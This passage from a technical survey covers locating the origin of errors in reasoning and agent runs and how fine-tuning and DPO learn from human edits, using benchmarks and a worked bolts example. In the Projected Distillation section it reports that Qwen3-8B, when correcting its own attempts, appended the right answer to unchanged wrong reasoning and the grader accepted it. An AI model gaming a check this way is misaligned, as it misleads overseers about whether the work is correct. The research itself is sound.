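*Precise Debugging Benchmark* uses related measures on programs with up to four planted bugs. Its precision measure resembles origin precision, but its recall measure counts the bugs a model repaired, wherever it made the change. On single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed the tests about 76% of the time, but GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of 40% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 72%. The benchmark places bugs at least three lines apart to keep them independent. Spacing errors apart works less well in a worked solution, where step 5 may depend on step 1, so it is safer to plant one error at a time.

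Results on planted errors depend on which model wrote them. In the same benchmark, models repaired 83% of the bugs written by GPT-5.1-Codex but only 68% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Natural errors, unlike planted ones, may come in groups and take more than a changed number to fix. The model also writes the surrounding text to fit its own error, whereas a planted error may clash with the sentences around it and be easier to notice. Editors who suspect a test will also search harder than usual.

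To check for such differences, a project can add a smaller set of real mistakes whose origin several people have already agreed on. These will mostly be clear cases. If recall is much lower on them than on the planted errors, the result for planted errors probably overstates recall in ordinary use.

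## Tracing an edit back to the origin

Most collections of edits don't record what the editor thought had gone wrong, and whoever analyses them later can't ask. The analyst has only the original output, the edited text and the diff. The simplest guess is that the origin is the earliest step changed in the diff. This is right for edits C and D, which both change step 1 of the bolts solution, but wrong for edits A and B, where it gives step 5 and step 2 respectively.

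*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) treats the decisive error as the earliest member of a set that contains the error and every step it affected. Editors change only the steps in that set that they notice and bother to fix, and they also make changes for taste. The earliest edited step may therefore not be the decisive error, so it is safer to use the edit as the start of a search.

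### A procedure for edits already collected

The procedure below is a synthesis of several published methods. There seems to be no published test of the whole sequence on people's edits.

1. Split the original output into steps, each small enough to make one inference.
2. Record the premises of each step, meaning the earlier steps and the parts of the question that it uses.
3. Map the diff onto the steps. Assign an insertion to the gap between two steps.
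4. For each changed step, ask whether the original version was right given its premises.
5. If it was, check the steps it used in the same way, including those the editor left alone. Continue until a step fails or only the question is left.
6. Test the candidate. Repair it, let the model regenerate the rest several times, and compare the success rate with that of regenerations that keep the step as it was.

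Steps 4 and 5 look for an unjustified step, and step 6 checks whether it is also the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction rescues the answer. For three of the bolts edits, the search goes like this:

| Edit | Changed steps | Changed steps that were wrong given their premises | Unedited steps checked | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | none | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 2–5 | none | 1 | 1 |
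| D | 1–5 | 1 | none | 1 |

With edit A, the original steps 5, 4, 3 and 2 are each right given the numbers they use. Only step 1 is wrong given its inputs, which are the 15 and the 24 in the question, so the error started there. The edit provided a starting point for the trace and the correct total, but a complaint that the answer should be £90 would have provided both.

The new step 2 in edit B contains an unexplained 360, which is an extra clue. A new value without a source suggests that an unedited step should have supplied it. A program could search for such values without judging any step, but it would also flag numbers that the editor had worked out in their head.

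For edit D, the search covers only the edited steps, but it has to compare the original steps with each other. The original "10% of 340 = 34" looks wrong next to the corrected 360, so anyone who checks the original steps against the edited text will also blame steps 2 to 5.

The test for all three edits changes 340 to 360, has the model regenerate steps 2 to 5, and counts how often the result matches the editor's £90. Edit C doesn't provide this target, because its text still ends in £85. The test also can't confirm a mistake that the model usually recovers from on its own.

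Sometimes the search reaches the question without finding a wrong step. The editor may have changed the text for taste, the question itself may contain the mistake, or the checker may have missed a wrong step. Step 4 is the weakest part of the procedure because the checker can miss errors. For example, if a model accepts 15 × 24 = 340 as correct, the search will continue past the step where the error began.

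Insertions need slightly different treatment. If the model left out the faulty bolts and the editor added a line about them, the step to check is the one after the added line, where the model packs all 360 bolts into bags even though some in the question are faulty.

### What a complete rewrite leaves

The diff for edit E marks nearly every step, so mapping it onto the steps barely helps us find where the error began. We can still start the search from the original's final answer, as we do for edit A. The rewrite gives us the correct total and a second solution to compare with the first.

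HPFA, by Zhu and colleagues, compares a failed attempt with a successful one by the same model. A language model splits both attempts into small steps, merges the steps that perform the same operation, and records which steps depend on which. HPFA then works backward from the successful attempt's answer until it reaches a step that both attempts share. The candidates for the error's origin are the steps in the failed attempt that come after this shared step and have no counterpart in the successful one. HPFA repairs each candidate and regenerates the rest. If no repair works, it goes further back.

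This would help little with edit E. The rewrite works out how many bags a crate fills, while the original counts bolts, so the only operation they clearly share is the last one, multiplying the number of bags by £5. The original has no later step that could be a candidate. Two attempts by one model will probably be more alike than these two are.

On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, whose solutions averaged 12.4 steps, HPFA found a repair that led to the right answer in 64.6% of failed attempts, compared with 54.9% when it did not use the dependencies between steps. On grade-school problems, whose solutions averaged 8.2 steps, using the dependencies lowered the rate from 81.4% to 76.9%. The gain was largest, at 18.6 percentage points, on a set of coding tasks that averaged 18.2 steps. Comparing the two versions may therefore be enough for an answer as short as the bolts solution.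 All these rates include some luck, because HPFA accepts a single successful regeneration and has no baseline.

### Checking each step from both sides

Step 4 of the procedure looks only at what comes before a step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that this is too little, because a wrong step can seem plausible until later steps reveal the problem. Their method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), also looks at what comes next. It needs no training, and a language model makes all the judgements:

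1. **Incoming check.** Does the step follow from the question and the earlier steps?
2. **Outgoing check.** Is the step a valid basis for the next one? The last step passes automatically.
3. **Refinement.** If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits it and its successor into smaller pieces and judges them again. A conflict that disappears was only a product of the coarse split.
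4. **Shortlist.** The first step that fails the incoming check, or whose conflict survives refinement, is the exposure point. The model then reads the whole solution and proposes possible origins. PRO keeps up to five candidates and makes sure that the exposure point is among them.
5. **Trial repairs.** The model rewrites each candidate on the basis of the steps before it, then repeats the two checks on the new version.
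6. **Final choice.** The model picks one candidate, taking into account the order of the steps, the exposure point and the results of the repairs. If its pick is not on the shortlist, PRO returns the exposure point.

The paper supports the second check with two theorems. Let Iᵢ be 1 if step i passes the incoming check and 0 if it fails, and let Oᵢ be the same for the outgoing check. A method that only looks backwards stops at

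τ_seq = min { i : Iᵢ = 0 },

while PRO, before refinement, stops at

τ_exp = min { i : Iᵢ = 0 or Oᵢ = 0 }.

The first theorem is that τ_exp ≤ τ_seq, and that τ_exp is sometimes strictly smaller. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since adding a second way to fail can only make the first failure earlier or leave it unchanged. The second theorem is that τ_exp can't always be determined from the incoming checks alone. This is nearly as immediate, because the definition of τ_exp also includes the outgoing checks. Neither theorem shows that a step that fails the outgoing check is the origin.

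A wrong step passes the outgoing check if the next step builds on it consistently. For example, "10% of 340 = 34" follows correctly from the statement that there are 340 bolts. If the model misses the false product in the incoming check, every step of the bolts solution may pass both checks, in which case PRO will report no error. The outgoing check helps most when the later text departs from the error. It would catch the 340 in the text after edit B, where the next step uses 360.

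The trial repairs have a similar weakness. Suppose step 1 gives 350 bolts and the half bag in step 4 is the exposure point. PRO may put step 1 on the shortlist and correct it to 360. But the paper doesn't describe regenerating the later steps, so step 2 would still take 10% of 350, and the correct repair would fail the outgoing check. The model could still correctly choose step 1 at the end, because it also considers the rest of the solution, but the failed check would count against that choice.

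### What PRO gains and what it costs

Wang and colleagues compare PRO with several methods, including GoV (Graph of Verification), which checks each part of a solution only against what precedes it. One test uses number-triangle sums, which require a longer chain of dependent steps as the triangle grows. PRO scored 56.54% to GoV's 46.62% on the largest triangles, but 98.37% to GoV's 99.40% on the smallest.

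The researchers attribute the growing advantage to the longer distance between an error and the point where it becomes visible. That is plausible, but PRO also makes more model calls per solution, and the extra checking alone might help with long problems. The test used only one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

The medical test contained 450 pieces of reasoning, half of them with a planted error. PRO located more errors than GoV with all four models, but it also raised more false alarms on correct reasoning.

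| Model | Errors located, GoV | Errors located, PRO | False alarms, GoV | False alarms, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% | 40.0% | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9% | 38.2% | 19.6% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% | 42.2% | 40.9% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 27.1% | 11.6% | 13.3% |

With three of the models, PRO also beat every other method in the comparison. With DeepSeek, asking for a verdict on the whole text located 44.9% of the errors but raised a false alarm on two thirds of the correct texts. False alarms matter less when tracing an edit, because the edit is already some evidence of an error, but they still matter in collections where many edits are stylistic.

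One medical case, about a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes, illustrates the intended use. The planted error is in step 2, which commits too early to a causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 read well, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug that increases urine output. GoV flags step 5, while PRO flags step 2, the labeled error. But it is hard to see how the early claim would lead to the wrong substance, so step 5 may contain a second error. In that case, GoV found a real mistake that was not the first.

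On grade-school math solutions in which people had marked the first error, PRO's lead over GoV ranged from 0 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The two tied with Qwen2.5-32B, and the researchers also used that model to measure what parts of PRO contributed by removing them.

| Version of PRO | Errors located |
|---|---|
| Complete | 68.1% |
| Without the outgoing check | 58.9% |
| Without refinement | 50.7% |
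| Without the shortlist and final choice | 44.9% |
| Without all three | 56.3% |

Dropping only refinement, or only the shortlist and final choice, gave a worse result than dropping all three parts. The outgoing check probably flags many sound steps and needs the later stages to clear them. Anyone who uses the outgoing check for step 4 of the tracing procedure should therefore use the later stages too.

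### Following information through a long run

PRO's outgoing check compares neighbouring steps. In the log of an agent team, a step may use something that another agent found ten steps earlier, so a search for the origin needs a record of who used what. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds this record first. A language model identifies links, such as those between a request and its reply or between a retrieved value and the calculation that uses it. It then lists suspicious steps and traces where each one got its information and what later steps did with it. The model chooses the decisive error from the resulting graph.

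In one example, a team of agents has to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. An agent called WebSurfer retrieves a table at step 12, and another agent, Assistant, uses it to compare the rankings at step 16. At step 19, the team reports five shared films, but the correct number is six. DeFA links the steps as 12 → 16 → 19.

Suppose a user had edited the five to a six. The original step 19 correctly reports the result of step 16, so the search moves back to step 16, where Assistant leaves out *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth in the domestic ranking, and includes *Wonder Woman 1984*, which is just below it. The table from step 12 has both films in the right place. Step 16 received correct information and produced a wrong result, which makes it the origin. The human label is also step 16. Without the link to step 12, it would be hard to tell whether Assistant had misread the table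 or WebSurfer had retrieved a bad one.

The links also improved results on the 184 labelled runs of the Who&When benchmark. With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the marked step in 52.7% of runs, compared with 40.2% when Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but withheld the links between them from the final choice. The marked step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, so most of DeFA's errors came from choosing the wrong candidate rather than leaving out the right one.

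EMFA, a method from Liao and colleagues, is the closest to the tracing procedure described above. It starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and collects the earlier steps that supplied that step's information. It then labels those steps in order, each as a source of the error, a carrier that passes it on, or a place where the run recovered. A carrier becomes a candidate only if it adds a new mistake or makes an important decision.

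EMFA searches separately for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful action. Such runs may have no wrong value to trace, so a search that only follows values back from an edited answer may fail to find the origin of the error. On the shorter runs in Who&When, which have at most ten steps, removing the loop search lowered the share of correctly identified steps from 50.0% to 33.3%. On the longer runs, removing it made almost no difference.

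The search can also find more than one faulty step. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that has to find the missing character in an Unlambda program. At step 8, WebSurfer returns incomplete definitions. At step 9, the coordinating agent passes them on without checking. At step 12, Assistant invents a solution based on them and answers "k", when the missing character is a backtick. DCFA names step 12 as the origin, because correcting step 8 or 9 would reduce the damage without fully resolving the failure.

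A search that works backwards from the answer would reach step 12 first and stop there, since incomplete definitions don't justify an invented answer. That matches DCFA's result, but it wouldn't if better definitions at step 8 had been enough to save the run. Earlier steps are therefore worth testing too when the first candidate also had faulty inputs. DCFA uses a model to predict the corrected run rather than rerunning the team, and the program then measures how closely the predicted answer resembles the true one.

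Language models used as judges may, like people, tend to blame the place where an error shows. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, found that judges most often wrongly blamed agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible. They call this visibility bias. But these agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, so the judges may partly have been relying on a pattern that is often correct.

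### Scores on Who&When

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025 and tested three ways of asking GPT-4o for the decisive step. The benchmark has two parts: 58 runs of a single hand-crafted agent team, with up to 130 steps each, and 126 shorter runs of teams that an algorithm assembled. On the hand-crafted part, the best method found the step marked as decisive in 8.77% of runs without access to the correct answer, compared with 4.16% for random guessing. This method showed GPT-4o the run one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake the model reported. In a further test, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 13.79%.

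Those scores are now out of date. The table compares them with results from the second half of 2026. Where the papers report only separate scores, the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Reported by | Model | Hand-crafted | Algorithm-generated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time (2025) | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 8.8% | 15.3% | 13% |
| One step at a time (2026) | Jin and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.0% | 32.0% | 28% |
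| DCFA | Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 24.1% | 47.6% | 40% |
| ReCast | Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 33.3% | 45.4% | 42% |
| EMFA | Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% | 45% |
| DeFA | Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | – | – | 53% |

EMFA offers the most direct comparison with the 2025 result, because it also uses GPT-4o and isn't given the correct answer. Its score on the hand-crafted runs is nearly four times as high. DCFA is given the correct answer. ReCast uses the model's internal activity at each step, where the other methods prompt a model for a judgment. It ranks the steps with a small network that Jin and colleagues trained on other agent runs with marked errors.

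Better models explain part of the progress. The old method of showing one step at a time scores about twice as high with GPT-5.6 Luna as it did with GPT-4o. But newer models don't always help. On the hand-crafted runs, EMFA scored lower with three more recent open models (24.6% to 29.3%) than with GPT-4o, perhaps because its instructions suit GPT-4o.

Small differences in the table mean little. EMFA's 32.8% is 19 of 58 runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 46%, so ReCast's half-point lead is negligible. The labels are also uncertain, so a perfect method might not score 100%. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the runs, and in the first round each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels.

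A method can also score well because the marked steps tend to fall in predictable positions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step is right 96% of the time on one test set of retail tasks. On Who&When's hand-crafted runs, it found no clear skill beyond such rules (p = 0.25). Always naming the first step is right in only 1.7% of those runs, so that rule, at least, can't explain the recent scores.

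Long runs remain difficult. DeFA identified the right step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. Near misses are common but of limited use, because three steps either way covers most of a ten-step run, and two thirds of the runs in Who&When are no longer than that. When shown the whole run at once and asked for the step, GLM-5.2 gave the exact step in 17.9% of cases and came within three steps in 68.5%, close to DeFA's 71.7%.

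Planted errors are much easier to locate than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, consists of runs in which researchers inserted the error. The simple request that found the exact step in 17.9% of Who&When runs found it in 69.7% of the Pro runs that Deng and colleagues used. ReCast reached 91.4% on Pro after training on other runs from the same benchmark, but only 27.0% and 35.7% on two sets of natural failures. Building a benchmark can also leave information in the data that reveals where the errors are, and *BLADE* (2026) removes this information.

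These scores don't show how well a method could do with a person's edit, which often supplies the correct answer and sometimes a good hint about the location. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, telling GPT-4o the correct answer raised its score on the shorter runs from 15.3% to 25.5% when it read one step at a time. On the hand-crafted runs, the score fell from 8.8% to 7.0%, a difference of about one run, although the paper states that the answer helped in every case. An edit like A, which gives only the right total, may therefore help a lot in a short solution but very little in a long one.

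## What a model learns from an edit that misses the origin

Many teams train on edits without first tracing the error to its origin. What the model then learns depends on the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. The usual losses for edits are those of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. If the editor left the wrong 340 in the bolts solution unchanged, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce it, and direct preference optimization doesn't act on it.

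### Fine-tuning on the edited text

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the edited text. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the edited text, y⁺_t its t-th token and y⁺_{<t} the tokens before that one. The model, with parameters θ, gives the t-th token the probability π_θ(y⁺_t | x, y⁺_{<t}). The loss is

L_SFT = − Σ_t log π_θ(y⁺_t | x, y⁺_{<t}).

Every token in the edited text contributes to this sum, so training raises them all, whether or not the editor changed them.

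Training raises the probabilities of some tokens more than others. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the gradient of log p with respect to these scores has a total size of 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This size, which we can call the push on a token, is close to 0 for a token the model was almost certain to write and close to 2 for one it was very unlikely to write.

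To compare the edits, suppose that each number is one token and that after "15 × 24 =" the model gives 340 a probability of 0.5 and 360 a probability of 0.4. Everywhere else, it gives 0.98 to the number that follows from the text so far and 0.01 to any particular other number. With these invented values, the push is 1.0 on the 340 in step 1, 1.2 on a 360 in its place, 0.04 on a later number that follows from the text, and 1.98 on a later number that doesn't.

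After edits A and B, the text still contains "15 × 24 = 340", so fine-tuning pushes the 340 up by 1.0. Since probabilities add up to 1, the correct 360 becomes less likely. The damage is greatest when the model was unsure and might otherwise have got the multiplication right next time.

Fine-tuning on the text from edit C makes the model more likely to write 360 in step 1, but also more likely to write the 340 in "10% of 340" straight afterwards, with a push of 1.98. The model learns to multiply correctly and then continue without using the result. Only edits D and E give it a text that is correct throughout.

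If a team leaves the unchanged tokens out of the loss, fine-tuning on A or B no longer raises the probability of the 340 in step 1, but doesn't lower it either.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the original output as well, which we can call y⁻. Its loss is

L_DPO = − log σ(M), where

M = β [ log (π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ].

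π_ref is a copy of the model frozen before training, so each ratio measures how much more or less likely a text has become. The constant β is positive, and a smaller value lets the model move further from the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the margin M into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the edited text gains probability relative to the original.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, write the same loss out token by token. Let

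ℓ_t(y) = log π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_{<t}).

The margin is then

M = β [ Σ_t ℓ_t(y⁺) − Σ_t ℓ_t(y⁻) ].

Suppose the first change is at position k. Before k, the two texts contain the same tokens after the same preceding text, so ℓ_t(y⁺) = ℓ_t(y⁻) and the terms cancel:

M = β [ Σ_{t≥k} ℓ_t(y⁺) − Σ_{t≥k} ℓ_t(y⁻) ].

Throughout training, tokens before the first change get no direct gradient, but tokens after it do. This includes later tokens that appear in both texts, because the text before them differs.

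The table applies this to the bolts edits, using the invented probabilities. DPO also multiplies every push by the same factor, β(1 − σ(M)), which the table leaves out.

| Edit | First change | Main pushes up | Main pushes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 5 | £90 after "17 × £5 =" (1.98) | £85 in the same place (0.04) |
| B | step 2 | 360 after "10% of" (1.98) | nine numbers that follow from the 340 (0.04 each) |
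| C | step 1 | 360 after "15 × 24 =" (1.2); 340 after "10% of" (1.98) | 340 after "15 × 24 =" (1.0) |
| D | step 1 | 360 after "15 × 24 =" (1.2) | 340 after "15 × 24 =" (1.0); nine numbers that follow from it (0.04 each) |

With A, nearly all of the training signal reinforces a false equation. With B, DPO lowers the probability of nine numbers that are all correct given the 340, while the wrong 340 itself cancels out. C corrects the multiplication but pushes hardest toward the number that contradicts the correction.

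D gives the best signal of the four, but only one of the ten numbers it changes is the origin. The other nine are inherited, so DPO also lowers the probability of "34" after "10% of 340", where it is the correct inference. This does little harm at first, because the pushes on the nine inherited numbers add up to 0.72 over both texts, compared with 2.2 at the origin.

However, the downward push on a token grows as the token's probability falls. If the probability of that 34 drops from 0.98 to 0.5, the push on it rises from 0.04 to 1.0. Long or aggressive training could therefore damage correct arithmetic. Dutulescu and colleagues found that ordinary DPO lost almost all its benchmark performance when they reduced β from 0.02 to 0.002, and they suspect that penalties on correct tokens are part of the reason.

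Some evidence supports the assumption that inherited tokens have high probabilities. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in a wrong passage, the first token usually has a low probability and the later tokens have notably higher ones. This result concerns neighbouring tokens, and the pattern may be weaker between steps.

### Extra weight on the changed tokens

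If only a few tokens differ, it seems natural to make them count for more. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, did this for models that describe images. They replaced log π(y | x) in the DPO loss with

(1/N) [ Σ_{t unchanged} log π(y_t | x, y_{<t}) + γ Σ_{t changed} log π(y_t | x, y_{<t}) ],

where γ is greater than 1 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of changed ones. Dividing by N stops longer texts from getting higher scores.

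Suppose the bolts solution has 60 tokens and γ is 5. With edit D, the ten changed numbers go from 17% of the total weight to 50%. The origin gets a tenth of that share whatever γ is, because the formula gives the first 340 the same weight as its copies. With edit B, the nine changed numbers receive 47% of the weight, and none of that goes to the origin because the editor didn't change it.

Dividing by length can also disturb the cancellation. If the editor adds words, the edited text's length N⁺ is larger than the original's length N⁻. Each token before the first change then keeps a net weight of 1/N⁺ − 1/N⁻, which is negative, so training slightly lowers the probability of all these tokens, right or wrong.

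The method worked well on its own task. Annotators corrected false passages in image descriptions for 1,400 prompts. The descriptions averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. After training, the share of responses that misdescribed an object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, although the weighting was only one part of the recipe. Mistakes in an image description are often independent, since a wrong colour in one corner doesn't usually follow from a wrong number in another, so most corrections probably did fall on the origin of an error.

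Two methods from 2024 applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. In *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to find the first wrong step of a solution and then rewrite the solution with as few changes as possible. One part of their loss trains the main model to imitate the rewritten solution, with extra weight on every token that the diff marks as replaced or added. These weights don't take into account where the error originated, although the second model has located that step.

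*TLCR* (2024) has GPT-4 minimally revise the worse of two answers. Deleted or replaced tokens are labeled negative and added ones positive, similar to the word labels for post-edited translations. A second model learns to predict these labels from the text and gives each token a reward between −1 and 1. An edit like D would teach this second model that "34" after "10% of 340" is a bad token.

GAW-PO, from October 2026, takes its weights from gradients instead of the diff. For each token of the rejected text, Dutulescu and colleagues compare the parameter change that would make that token more likely with the change that would make the preferred text more likely. They also compare it with the average change for all preferred texts in the data. The larger of the two similarities is the score s_t, and the token's penalty has the weight

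w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|),

where max|s| is the largest absolute score in that response. A token that resembles preferred behaviour thus gets a smaller penalty. Since the fraction is always between −1 and 1, the weights run from 0.27 to 0.73.

This might spare the 34, because taking 10% of 340 and taking 10% of 360 use much the same skill. But it would make edits A and B worse. GAW-PO reweights only the rejected text, so a token before the first change counts fully in the chosen text and only partly in the rejected text. Its net weight, 1 − w_t, is positive, so the wrong 340 becomes more likely, as it does with fine-tuning.

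Dutulescu and colleagues tested the method on about 209,000 ordinary preference pairs, not edits. It raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 41.0 to 42.0, and two of them account for nearly three quarters of that gain.

### What the theory of user edits assumes

Misra and colleagues derived guarantees for both losses when the data are users' own edits. Write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user turns response y into y′, and π* for the ideal model. Their main assumption, the balance equation, is

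q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

The analysis assumes that if the ideal model assigns y′ three times the probability of y, users are three times as likely to change y into y′ as the reverse. It also assumes that the user has at least some small probability g of turning any given response into the single best one, and that training could produce the ideal model. The result for DPO also requires data that cover enough different responses.

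Under these assumptions, DPO's error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Fine-tuning may leave an error proportional to (1 − g) times the distance between the original model and the ideal one, because it trains the model to imitate partial corrections as if they were complete.

Whether the guarantee for DPO helps with edits like B depends on what "ideal" means. In this analysis, the ideal model is the one whose responses need the least editing, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If users never notice the 340, a response that contains it but is otherwise correct counts as needing no editing. DPO could then meet its guarantee by training a model to produce text like the result of edit B.

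Editors who always stop once the total is right also break the assumption about g, because they would leave the text after edit A as it is, and that text could never become the best response.

The experiments used language models to simulate users with hidden preferences about emails and summaries, such as brevity. "Strong" users enforced all their preferences in every edit, while "weak" users enforced a random selection of theirs. In every test, a strong user edited the trained models' responses, and the table shows how much editing they still needed relative to their length.

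| Training | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

DPO did better than fine-tuning in both tasks when the edits came from weak users, as the theory predicts. With strong users, DPO did better on one task and fine-tuning on the other.

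A weak user's incomplete edits do less harm than edits that miss an origin. The selection is random, so every preference appears in some edits, whereas an editor who trusts the arithmetic will miss the 340 every time. These tasks also contain nothing like propagation, because brevity doesn't follow from any of the other preferences. Using both losses worked best for summaries, but on edit B the fine-tuning loss would raise the probability of the 340 again.

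### Training on the changed tokens alone

*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence. The method starts with problems that a small model gets wrong in all 16 attempts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, receives a failed attempt and the correct answer, and changes only what it must to make the attempt correct. The small model trains on the pair, then makes new attempts for the next round of corrections.

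The loss is DPO with both sums restricted to the tokens in the diff. This is the extreme case of giving changed tokens extra weight, since unchanged tokens get none. The restriction makes almost no difference for edits A and B. For edit C, it removes the push towards "10% of 340", so the loss only raises the probability of 360 and lowers that of 340 in step 1. Edit C therefore gives this loss its cleanest signal, even though it leaves the customer with the wrong total. Edit D gives the same signal plus nine inherited changes.

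Deshmukh and colleagues compared six losses on the 122 grade-school problems Qwen3-8B had always failed. "Own successes" means fine-tuning the model on the attempts it now gets right by itself.

| Loss | Success on the 122 problems | Success on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on changed tokens, plus own successes | 60.1% | 93.8% |
| DPO on whole texts, plus own successes | 55.2% | 91.1% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections, plus own successes | 48.4% | 87.7% |
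| DPO on whole texts | 47.0% | 90.2% |
| DPO on changed tokens | 44.0% | 92.0% |
| Own successes only | 9.6% | 94.4% |

Restricting DPO to the changed tokens helped only in combination with the model's own successes. DPO compares the two texts but doesn't require either to become more likely, so the probability of the better one can fall too. Earlier work attributed this to pairs that differ in only a few words, as edits do, but *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the similarity of the two texts in the model's internal representations predicts the fall better than edit distance. Fine-tuning on text known to be right counteracts the fall, but a team using user edits would have to check that the edited text is right.

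The two best losses differ by about six problems out of 122, and the model had trained on those same problems. In another experiment, training on 501 hard competition problems raised the success rate on unseen problems from 1.3% to 5.6%, so the model also learns something that generalizes.

The researchers also measured how far a correction is from what the model would write, using the likelihood shift

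Λ = log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − log π_θ(y⁻ | x).

Small corrections, averaging 276 changed tokens, had a median shift of −86 and led to 56% success on the hard problems. Rewrites with 1,061 changed tokens had a shift of −433 and led to 25%. Success on other problems fell as well, from 92% to 81%. Replacing the attempt with the dataset's own solution, much like edit E, led to 49% success on the hard problems and 74% on the others.

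In these corrections, 94 to 95% of the shift came from the changed tokens. The rest came from shared tokens after the first change. Edits that miss the origin or its consequences can look quite different, as the invented probabilities show:

| Edit | Numbers changed | Likelihood shift | Part from changed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| B | 9 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| C | 1 | −4.8 | −0.2 |
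| D | 10 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

D changes the most numbers but has by far the smallest shift, because every later number follows from the corrected 360. A small diff therefore doesn't guarantee that the edited text is close to what the model would write. The last two columns may provide an easy check for edits like C. If most of the shift comes from tokens the editor didn't change, the editor has probably left some consequences uncorrected. A and B are harder to detect. If the model had given the 340 a probability close to 1, D would also have had a large shift, all of it from changed numbers.

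None of the six losses used edits that miss the origin, although Qwen3-8B produced some when the researchers had it correct its own attempts. It added the right answer to unchanged wrong reasoning, as in edit A, and the grader accepted the result. The researchers then told the model to derive the answer instead, so they never measured the effect of training on such edits.

Edits collected from a product's logs correct an older version of the model, and they stay the same as training proceeds. When the researchers reused one fixed set of corrections throughout training, success on the hard problems levelled off near 20%, compared with 37% when they refreshed the corrections. Success on other problems fell to 60% of its original level. On a larger dataset that the model went through only twice, fixed corrections did slightly better than refreshed ones, so the problem may be heavy reuse rather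 than outdated corrections.

### Planting the error so that the diff marks it

Another way to make the diff match the origin is to start from a correct solution and add the mistake. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, call their version RISE. (Methods such as Intervention Training instead begin with a real failure and correct its first wrong step.)

1. The model solves a problem five times, and the researchers keep one correct and one incorrect solution.
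2. The same model plants a small error in each step of the correct solution, by replacing, swapping or deleting about ten tokens. For example, it may change a number or drop a term.
3. A filter discards edits that changed too much.
4. DPO compares a correct step with its altered version, given the correct steps before it. It also compares the two full solutions from step 1.
5. If the correct text becomes less likely than it was before training, an extra term raises it again.

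For the bolts, the pair would be "15 × 24 = 360" and "15 × 24 = 340", with no steps after either. The altered step is the origin because the steps before it are correct, and no later steps can inherit its error.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-7B on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 52.2% |
| Full solutions only | 88.3% | 58.2% |
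| Planted errors only | 88.0% | 58.1% |
| Both | 88.4% | 59.9% |

The model learned about as much from pairs of single steps as from pairs of full solutions, and using both added 1.7 points on MATH, a modest gain for a diff that matches the origin exactly. With Llama-3.1-8B, planted errors added about one point on each test. Planting more errors didn't always help, since Qwen2-7B did best with one per problem.

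The comparison doesn't show how much less a model learns when an edit misses the origin, because the full-solution pairs are separate attempts, not edits of one another. The pairs also include the original mistake, and DPO lowers its probability along with that of everything else in the rejected solution after the two solutions diverge.

### Why a downstream edit may still help

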